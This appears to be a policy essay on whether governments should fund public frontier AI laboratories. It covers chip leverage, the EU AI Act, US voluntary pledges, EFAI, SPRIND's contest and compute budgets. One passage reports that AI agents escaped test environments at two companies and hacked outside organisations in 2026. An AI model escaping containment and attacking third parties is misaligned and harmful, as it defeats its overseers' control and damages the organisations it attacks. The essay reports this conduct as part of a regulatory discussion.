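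Advanced chips may be the most valuable thing a government can withhold. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes that a company could accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run only if it submitted to oversight, and that a country could import chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation. Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that countries control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Even a very rich company would struggle to replace its chip supply, so *S* − *A* is very large.

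A government can withhold chips through licences and export controls, whether or not it has a laboratory. Belfield acknowledges that his plans would make much less sense if developers found ways to train frontier models with far less compute, or with chips scattered across many sites.

### Expertise and a second supplier

A public project would employ people who had built frontier models. They would know which safety tests were practical, how long those tests took, and what a developer could leave out of a report about them. A regulator that drew on their knowledge would be better at catching violations, which would raise *p* in the inequality. It could also write rules that achieved the same safety at a lower cost to developers, which would lower *C*.

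The project could also give the government a second supplier. A department that relies on one company's models can't easily insist on safety terms, because the company may refuse and the department has no other supplier. If a public laboratory had a good enough model, the department could use that model instead.

But the company would lose only the value of the contract. If government purchases made up $1 billion of the large company's $50 billion in revenue, it would lose less by giving them up than by following rules that cost $2.5 billion. The government would be more likely to win narrower terms, such as extra tests on the models it bought.

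A public project would also buy chips, and it could use its orders to ask for better security. Brundage says many AI companies would like chips that make models harder to steal, but each has little bargaining power with Nvidia because everyone is competing for its products. He thinks governments will probably have to push for these features.

This leverage would last only if the public models stayed close enough to the frontier for departments to use them. If the laboratory fell far behind, its staff's knowledge would also go out of date. Even a successful laboratory would create a conflict of interest, because the government would be regulating the laboratory's competitors, and officials might be stricter with the companies than with their own colleagues at the laboratory. Chatham House also reports a concern that a central institution would draw safety researchers away from the leading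 companies, where they can watch for risks as the work happens.

Governments can gain some of this expertise more cheaply. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, leads the tests. Its staff can study new frontier models this way, but they probably learn less about how training goes wrong than they would by training models themselves.

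### Regulating private developers directly

A public project may seem an indirect way to make companies follow safety rules, since a government can pass a law instead. A law also applies to developers that want nothing from the government, and enforcing it costs far less than building frontier models.

The European Union has taken this approach in its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out.

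Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how the powers escalate. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and then require the developer to reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses to provide information or access risks a smaller fine of up to 1 percent or €7.5 million.

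For the imaginary company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. It might rather pay that once than follow rules that cost it $2.5 billion a year. Losing the European market would be much worse. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, a ban on its models would put $10 billion a year at risk. The Commission has this leverage without having to build models itself, because European customers buy the company's models.

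The AI Act may also fail to cover accidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) got out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on reporting by Euronews. The Act exempts research, however, and some lawyers argue that this puts testing out of the Commission's reach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the opposing view, from people who spoke to Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can do little about an accident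 during testing, whereas a government that owned the laboratory could set rules for testing as well.

The European Commission has used its powers cautiously so far. It calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where these are not enough. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers.

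A law can have an effect even if enforcement starts slowly. The Commission issued no fines from its early cases in the first year of enforcing its Digital Services Act against large online platforms, but Christoph argues that the platforms took compliance more seriously once it started asking questions. He is more worried about staffing, because the unit that oversees the most powerful AI models is small and few independent experts can evaluate them. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

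The United States has relied mainly on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The government announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

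In December the companies agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

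A company that broke these promises would lose some goodwill and might make a law more likely. The risk of a law may matter more, since the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, wants legislators to go further. After the summer's incidents, she said companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate serious cases, according to LawAI.

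Supporters of a public project can reply that a law also needs expertise and political will. The American debate supports the point about expertise. Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that frontier models are very complex and hard for an outsider to examine. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had helped make an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Officials who had built frontier models could examine a company's work more confidently and update the rules sooner. A well-funded testing agency might provide much of the same help.

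The reply is weaker on political will. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. The government could do this without funding Anthropic's models or having any of its own. Yet Trump's executive order the same month made the vetting of new models voluntary, which Lawfare called "conspicuously hands-off". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* says the order continues government by broad executive discretion. The administration already had strong leverage over developers but had not committed itself to rules for using it.

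A public laboratory might still be easier to create than a safety law. Politicians often prefer spending money to restricting an industry, and Trump launched the Genesis Mission while opposing federal legislation on AI safety. But if governments chose a laboratory to avoid restricting companies, it would have to compete with those companies, and its rules would apply only to itself. An exclusive project would need a ban or a forced merger, and legislators who will not pass a safety law are unlikely to approve either. Belfield's scenarios start with domestic regulation, then add international inspections and limits on chip imports, and only then a joint project with allies. Chatham House also sees a CERN for AI as a supplement to regulation.

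## What governments have funded so far

The newest public AI project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is probably the closest to a CERN for AI. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a communiqué from the French president's office, EFAI will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a non-profit research laboratory, which should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

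### EFAI's money and computing time

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts EFAI's initial funding at over €1 billion, but most of that seems to be private money. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. If the total includes these commitments, the remaining €200 million or so could be public money or the value that the founders put on public computing time.

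The computing time may be worth more than the cash. EFAI would receive 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from an article on the French site FrenchWeb. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. The yearly total works out to about 11,400 chips running all year. That is a small fraction of what Reddel and Pataki thought a European project would need to compete with the leading companies.

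At an assumed price of €2 per chip per hour, renting the same computing time from a cloud company would cost €200 million a year, or €1 billion over five years. Adding the private commitments would bring this to about €1.8 billion. The reported total therefore probably leaves out most of the compute or values it well below the market price.

A laboratory can pay researchers with cash but not with computing time. Public supercomputers also have other users, so unless governments buy new machines, the hours that go to EFAI are unavailable to others, such as climate scientists. The private money is still only a commitment, and a partner that lost interest could delay its payments or try to withdraw.

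Compute is the more useful contribution as a source of leverage. Governments could grant machine time a few months at a time and stop it if the laboratory skipped a safety test. At the assumed price, EFAI would need its entire private income plus another €40 million to replace a year of lost compute. Its best alternative, *A* in the earlier inequality, is therefore poor, so it would have a strong reason to follow the rules. But the private partners would also have leverage over the laboratory, because it needs their money for salaries. If they wanted quick results and the governments wanted caution, the laboratory could not easily defy either.

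### What EFAI will build

EFAI's founders seem more interested in new kinds of AI than in a European copy of today's chatbots. Le Fil IA reports that the laboratory will study untried architectures (the basic designs of AI models). The project seems to have previously been called the European Frontier AI initiative. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists priorities from that time, including agents, reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and error), physical AI for robots and other machines, and world models. A world model predicts how a scene will change, such as where a cup will land if a robot arm knocks it off a table. A robot can use these predictions to compare actions before it moves.

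Whether EFAI becomes a public frontier project depends on how this research turns out. Telecompaper describes it as a joint laboratory for work on frontier models. But scientists who study untested designs normally start with small experiments and scale up only the designs that work. For some years, EFAI's models could be scientifically new but less capable than commercial ones. Safety rules that applied only to very large training runs would then not cover most of its work.

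EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS Research Institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Expert advisers could notice a dangerous line of research early, but to stop it they would need the support of someone with power over the laboratory's staff, money or machines.

The non-profit form may help with safety. The Centre for Future Generations argued this about a French, German and Commission plan that appears to have grown into EFAI. It said a public-private non-profit could concentrate on high-risk, high-reward research and would escape the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". EFAI would still have some reason to hurry, because its founders want to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers.

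Under the earlier plan, successful projects would also be handed to companies once private capital could fund them, and would then lose the protection of the non-profit form. A new company's investors might want a quick release, and the company could buy its own compute if governments threatened to withhold theirs. Governments that wanted their safety rules to last would have to write them into the contract transferring the technology to the company.

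### Ten start-ups instead of one laboratory

Germany is also funding a contest between start-ups, the Next Frontier AI Challenge, with a budget of €125 million from SPRIND, its Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation. On 17 July 2026 SPRIND (2026) announced ten finalists, three from Germany, two each from Britain, Switzerland and France, and one from Italy. The agency wants them to build AI laboratories that can compete with the United States and China over the coming decade.

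To qualify, a team had to propose an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement on some important measure, such as the amount of data or energy a model needs. Some finalists are working on world models for robots, and others on systems that keep learning from every interaction. One approach is to train a model on the weights of other neural networks, rather than on text or images, to make language models much more efficient.

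The contest lasts two years. After each of the first two stages, a jury of researchers, founders and people who have worked at frontier laboratories reviews the teams' progress and eliminates some teams.

| Stage | Teams | Grant per team | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, until February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| Second | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| Third, until autumn 2028 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

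A team that reaches the end of the contest can collect €26.5 million. SPRIND takes no shares in return and encourages the teams to raise private money before, during and after the contest. Johannes Otterbach, who helped to start it, said the grants would let the teams prove their science while "keeping the steering wheel firmly in their own hands". After the contest, SPRIND plans to help each of the three winners raise €1 billion from public and private investors.

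The cuts give SPRIND some leverage, but only for a short time. Suppose that all ten teams are equally good. Just before the first cut, each has a 60 percent chance of the second grant and a 30 percent chance of the third. On average, it can expect to receive a further

0.6 × €8 million + 0.3 × €15.5 million = €9.45 million.

If SPRIND could expel a team for breaking a safety rule, a team that cared only about money would follow any rule that cost it less than the grants it stood to lose, provided it expected SPRIND to catch violations. A winner that had raised €1 billion would have no more grants to lose, and SPRIND would have no vote on its board. SPRIND would therefore lose its leverage at about the time the company could first afford a large training run.

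Public investors could ask for safety terms when they contributed to the €1 billion, but they would be in a weak position if private investors offered the whole sum without such terms. SPRIND points out that two young European AI companies, AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London, had recently raised more than $1 billion each.

EFAI's governments would keep leverage over their laboratory for longer, because it would need computing time every year. They would also supervise only one organisation. However, EFAI's managers could commit most of its resources to a design that fails, whereas SPRIND can drop seven teams and still fund three.

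### Paying for infrastructure

Most of Europe's public money for AI development is going into buildings and chips. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion and the private one at €20 billion or more. Loupia's *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (2026) reports that the EU is providing €5 billion and that eighteen member states support the plan. The Commission wants researchers, companies and public bodies to have access to the machines, but private consortia will lead the projects. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the tender requires a "predominantly industrial,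 market-driven model". The Commission could attach safety rules to any computing time that the public pays for, but a developer that disliked the rules could rent commercial capacity in the same building. To prevent this, the Commission would have to make the operators apply the rules to every customer, much as NIH makes universities apply its rules to privately funded projects.

Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are donating $2.4 billion in AI credits to the US government's Genesis Mission, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*. Such credits usually cover a set amount of computing time or use of a company's models. The Energy Department can set rules for the scientists who use them, but it can't penalize the donors by refusing the gift, because that would save them money. A donor might even gain some leverage over the government,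 since a national laboratory that built its research around one company's models would struggle when the credits ran out.

### Public models that already exist

Switzerland has used public money to build a complete language model. Its two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion pieces of text in more than 1,000 languages. By the rule of thumb for training compute, this took about

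6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The team used up to 4,096 GPUs at a time on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. This was a large run for a public institution but well short of the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as Apertus. It estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 80 times as many as Apertus. In its developers' tests, Apertus did well against other fully open models. Few models are fully open, because developers that publish their models' weights usually keep the training data secret.

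The Apertus team published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Its licence lets anyone use and modify the model, including for profit. The team applied its strictest rules to the data, leaving out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if the text had been collected before they opted out. It also removed some personal information and changed the training method so that the model would memorise less text word for word. A charter based on Swiss values guides the model's answers on contested subjects.

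These rules protect authors, privacy and a national idea of fairness. They would do little to stop someone from using a much more capable model to plan a cyberattack. Apertus was also trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Developers of models below that level don't normally have to meet the Act's heavier safety duties.

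More than 1,000 researchers worked on BLOOM, an earlier public model trained in 2022 on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. Its licence bans a list of uses, such as spreading false information to harm others, and anyone who passes on a modified version must pass on the bans too. But a user can run the model on a private computer where nobody is watching, so *p*, the chance of being caught and penalised, is close to zero.

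Publishing the weights is easier to defend for a model like Apertus than for a frontier model. People who want to misuse AI can already download more capable models from private developers, so withholding Apertus would have done little to prevent misuse. Openness also lets outside researchers look for flaws. But a project that promised to publish everything might have to break that promise if its models became much more capable.

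Project Tapestry is an attempt to pool efforts like the Swiss one so that countries don't have to build models alone. Pooling small contributions provides only limited compute. Ten groups that each supplied as much compute as Apertus used would together have 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. They would also need to agree on rules for testing and release. A member that wanted stricter rules could threaten to leave, but the threat would be weak if the other nine could finish the model without it.

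### Safety conditions in practice

SPRIND's announcement contains no safety condition and does not mention safety as a factor in choosing the finalists. The teams had to promise a large technical improvement, and they must show progress to stay in the contest. The grant contracts may contain terms that are not in the announcement, and the teams must obey the same laws as any other company, including the AI Act if they offer models in the EU.

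Safety conditions can reasonably be left out at the start, because a team can't train a frontier model with €3 million and a long safety review could take up much of the seven months before the first cut. That reasoning is weaker for the later stages, when the teams have more money. Even a small grant can also greatly change what other developers are able to build, given what the teams are trying to achieve. If one of them found a way to train models with a tenth of the data or energy, a leading company could copy the method and use it with far more computing power.

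SPRIND could easily add a safety condition, because it already has a jury and set dates for eliminating teams. The jury could review safety plans as well as scientific merit, as NIH's panels did in 1976, and ask more of the three teams in the last stage than of the ten in the first.

The aims of these projects may explain why safety has not been more prominent. The Élysée presents EFAI as a way to advance "sovereign" AI research. The European Commission expects the gigafactories to promote industrial strength, productivity and technological autonomy, and SPRIND wants new competitors for American and Chinese companies. Officials with these aims have a reason to keep funding conditions light, since rules that take time to follow make it harder to catch up. NIH did not face this pressure in 1976, because American biologists were not trying to overtake a richer private industry.

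EFAI's governments have until the spring of 2027 to settle the terms on which the laboratory will use their machines. They could release the computing time in stages and ask for the results of safety tests before each larger training run. They could also decide in advance which capabilities would trigger tighter security, as in the Centre for Future Generations' plan for a CERN for AI. Such terms would be harder to impose later, once researchers have planned around the promised machine time and private partners have begun to expect results.

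## What a frontier lab costs and what public budgets could buy

At the rental price assumed above, EFAI's computing time would be worth about €200 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on compute roughly every two days in the third quarter of 2026, so EFAI's governments have little to offer such a company in return for following their rules.

### What the leading companies spend

A frontier developer's two large expenses are compute and staff. Compute requires chips, data centres to house them, and electricity. The developer uses it to run experiments, train each final model, and run the finished model for customers.

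Anthropic's costs are unusually well documented because the company published its accounts before a planned public share sale. Its operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue of $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The investment research site Sacra puts compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion of that. Another $2 billion was an accounting charge for a programme that matches donations to charity. Without that charge, compute would be nearly two-thirds of the total. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute and infrastructure, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

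OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Smaller developers also spend most of their money on compute. It took an estimated 57 to 70 percent of 2025 spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI figures reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026).

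Companies are also competing for a limited supply of compute. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of chip time rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic bought $5 billion of its third-quarter compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

A government with spare chips would have some leverage during such a shortage, because the company's best alternative is expensive. But it would need a great many chips, since all of EFAI's computing time would replace only about 1 percent of what Anthropic was buying on short-term contracts. The leverage might also be temporary, because Anthropic is building its own infrastructure to replace the short-term capacity and has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for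 compute. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop this growth.

### Why the final training run is only part of the bill

About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and development and half to running models for users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs for released models. If both patterns held in 2026, final training runs would take less than a quarter of its compute budget, or under $12.5 billion.

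Experiments use so much compute because developers can't tell in advance which designs will work at full size. They train many small models with different designs or data, then test the most promising at larger sizes before the final run, because some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. A laboratory that budgeted only for the final run would have to copy other people's designs or guess.

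Running the finished model also becomes expensive if many people use it. This takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), a third as many as training. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and then attracts a billion users, who each exchange 1,000 tokens with it a day. That adds up to 1 trillion tokens a day, so after 30 days the company has used as much compute serving users as it did on the final training run.

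But customers pay for this use. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times its total compute and infrastructure expense. A public laboratory could avoid most of the cost of serving users by publishing its weights and letting others run the model, as the Apertus team did. It would then have little income from customers, so taxpayers or private partners would have to pay for all its experiments. The closest comparison for such a laboratory is the half of OpenAI's compute spending that goes to research, which would be about $25 billion in 2026.

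### CFG's budget and CERN's

*CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the Brussels think tank CFG, itemises the budget for a European laboratory that could compete with these companies. It estimates the following costs for the first three years, in 2024 prices.

| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A percentage of the price of the chips |
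| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year each |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |
| Total | €31.5 billion | |

The total falls within CFG's published range of €30–35 billion, but the electricity figure looks too high given CFG's assumptions. CFG expected the chips to run at 80 percent of capacity and cooling to add a quarter to their power use, so the site would draw about 470 megawatts on average. Over three years, it would use 12.4 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about €0.9 billion at CFG's price. That price may be too low, because electricity in the EU can cost two or three times what it does in the United States and China, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion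 for 7 AI gigafactories*. Even if the price doubled to €0.14 per kilowatt-hour, electricity would be only about 5 percent of the budget. Getting a large enough grid connection could be a bigger problem than paying for the power.

CFG's chip count is out of date. Analysts often measure compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Each GB200 contains two newer chips, each doing a little over twice the work of an H100, so CFG's order would equal roughly a million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s and OpenAI about 1.7 million. CFG's laboratory would have been a serious competitor then. But in May 2026, Epoch AI expected both companies to roughly quadruple their compute during the year. If OpenAI did, it now has the equivalent of about 7 million H100s, seven times as much compute as the laboratory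 CFG designed to be competitive by 2026.

CERN's budget is much smaller than any of these. Its members pay roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs (about €1.4 billion) a year. CFG's laboratory would cost an average of €10.5 billion a year, more than seven times as much. Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending works out to nearly $40 billion (about €35 billion) a year, enough to pay for CFG's entire three-year plan.

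A public AI laboratory would also need a different pattern of funding from CERN's. CERN's main accelerator started up in 2008 and still has no equal, so a steady budget has kept the laboratory at the front of its field. AI chips are outclassed by newer ones within a few years. A public laboratory that bought the equivalent of a million H100s and then received a constant budget would fall further behind each year as long as its competitors kept increasing their spending. CFG points out that governments could at least rent out the chips if the laboratory failed. Renting them out would recover more of the money during a chip shortage like the present one than after it.

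The EU's gigafactories could provide compute on the scale that CFG wanted. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). If each chip did 2.5 times the work of an H100, a developer with sole use of one site for 100 days could carry out about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than xAI used for Grok 4. But Stan noted that only about €1 billion was committed at the launch. The sites will also have many customers, so a government that wanted one for a public laboratory would have to turn the other customers away or pay the private owners for the whole machine.

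### What EFAI's computing time could train

EFAI's reported 100 million GPU-hours a year equal about 11,400 chips running continuously. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data from one another, and a well-run project might get 40 percent of the maximum, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so EFAI could carry out

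10⁸ × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year.

That is about 7 times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and 23 times what the Swiss team used for Apertus. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. EFAI would have to use all its compute for three and a half years to match it. Developers now rarely disclose how much compute they use, but they are buying chips so fast that the largest runs of 2026 have probably exceeded Grok 4's.

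EFAI also needs compute for experiments. If it used a quarter of its annual compute to train its largest model, that model would get about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 7 percent of Grok 4's total. That would be enough to study models well beyond GPT-4's size and would exceed the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The true figure could be two or three times higher if the public machines have newer chips than the H100, since a GPU-hour can refer to any kind of GPU.

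A budget the size of CERN's, €1.4 billion a year, would buy more. If a laboratory spent 65 percent of it on compute at €2 per chip-hour, it could rent 455 million chip-hours a year, enough for about 6.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A quarter of that would be enough to train a model with about a third of Grok 4's compute. Europe could therefore fund a good research laboratory on that budget, but not one that keeps up with OpenAI.

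### An American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project

The US government could spend far more. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that if it matched its effort to build the atomic bomb or reach the Moon, a national project could reach a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times GPT-4's total and 400 times Grok 4's. They assumed political support and asked what money, chips and power would allow. They did not recommend such a project or predict that it would happen.

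The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP in its peak year, equal to about $122 billion in 2025. The Apollo programme peaked at about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho supposed that the government would spend the Apollo share for three years, with 80 percent of it going on hardware. A dollar's worth of H100 performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and they expected chips to give 30 percent more for the money each year. They assumed a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of the chips' maximum speed. They then doubled the result, because chips work twice as fast with less precise numbers. This gives

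0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

Berg and Ho also considered a case in which the government pooled the chips that American companies already had or were likely to buy. They projected from Nvidia's sales trends that these chips would be equivalent to 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline figure lies between the two results.

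The pooled chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was feasible because developers already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027. The government could give the project priority under the Defense Production Act, which lets it have urgent orders filled first.

Most of these assumptions now look cautious. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to 3 percent of US GDP and almost four times Apollo's peak share. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected the stock to roughly triple in 2026. If American companies own half of the resulting 60 million, they already have more than Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027. OpenAI alone expects to have more than 10 gigawatts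 of data centres in 2027.

The deadline looks much less realistic, because nobody has started the project and about a year remains. Berg and Ho warned that developers need time to work up to a very large run through a series of smaller ones. No single site would be large enough. Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 training runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). At that speed, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take about three and a half years, or half as long with the lower-precision number format that Berg and Ho assumed.

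As private investment grows, most of the chips for such a project will exist whether or not Congress pays for them, so the government would mainly need the power to take or rent them. It would have to look beyond the leading developers, because the five with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Cloud customers and systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements used much of the rest. Pooling all of this compute for 100 days would interrupt services that hundreds of millions of people use.

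A smaller American project could match one leading company for much less. OpenAI's $50 billion is about 0.16 percent of US GDP, less than half of the Manhattan Project's peak share. But this spending has been tripling each year, and two more years of such growth would bring it to $450 billion, or about 1.5 percent of GDP. Epoch AI doubts that the leading companies can grow at this pace for long, because they would soon be using most of the world's chips. A government might find it easier to keep up after growth slows, although it would start further behind.

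### Falling prices

One reply to the cost objection is that governments can wait for AI to become cheaper. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents per question.

These are the costs of using a model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different rate. If it fell just as fast, a model that cost $1 billion to train today would cost $77 million in a year and about $6 million in two years. A government willing to stay two years behind could then afford almost any model. Its researchers could study how such models fail, train experts for a regulator, and provide models for public services that don't need the latest system.

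Falling prices do not help a government catch up, because the leaders benefit from them too. With a constant budget, a public laboratory could buy 13 times as much capability-adjusted compute next year, while a company that quadrupled its budget could buy 52 times as much. The leading companies have spent more as compute became cheaper, because demand has grown faster than prices have fallen, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Reddel and Pataki warned in their case for a European laboratory that catching up would become more expensive the longer the EU waited. They are right about reaching the frontier, although the price of matching any particular model falls quickly.

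A cheap model from two years ago is useful for some safety work. A laboratory can use it to test a new method of monitoring AI agents, and the method may still work on later models, but the old model won't reveal a danger that first appears in this year's systems.

### New architectures

The other reply is that a public laboratory could find a design that needs much less compute. CFG advised Europe against trying to beat American companies at their own approach, because those companies have more experience and years of unpublished research. It proposed three to ten research programmes on neglected ideas, including systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. Companies tend to copy one another's methods, so a public laboratory could reasonably find something they had missed.

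EFAI has enough compute for the early stages of this work. If it divided its chips equally among five programmes, each could perform almost 3 × 10²⁵ operations a year, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That is plenty for testing an idea at several sizes. If one of the designs then proved ten times as efficient as current ones, EFAI's yearly compute would be equivalent to 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations with current designs, nearly three times the total used to train Grok 4.

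But a more efficient design may not reduce the total cost. CFG expects whichever approach works best to need a great deal of compute to become competitive, because many kinds of model improve as they get larger. Trying several approaches at once also takes more compute than trying one, and most will probably fail. CFG therefore asked for 200,000 superchips, even though it wanted Europe to avoid the American approach.

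EFAI would also find it hard to keep such a lead, since it plans to do open research and richer companies could copy its published designs. Keeping the design secret would extend its lead and give it something valuable to offer companies in return for following its safety rules. But the laboratory would then have to guard the secret from competitors and foreign governments, and give up some of the openness that attracts academic researchers.

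## Hiring the staff or taking over the companies that employ them

A public laboratory with enough chips would still need people who know how to train a frontier model, and most of them work for a few private companies. A government could try to hire them away, or it could take over the companies.

### What companies and governments pay

OpenAI gave its employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, on top of their salaries (Fore 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). It had about 4,000 employees, and the stock was worth 46.2 percent of its revenue (The Decoder, *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*). The average share of revenue at 18 large technology companies was about 6 percent. A few very large awards probably raise OpenAI's average, and the most sought-after researchers can earn far more. Calcalist,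 an Israeli business newspaper, cites reports that Meta offered some recruits hundreds of millions of dollars, and in a few cases as much as $1 billion.

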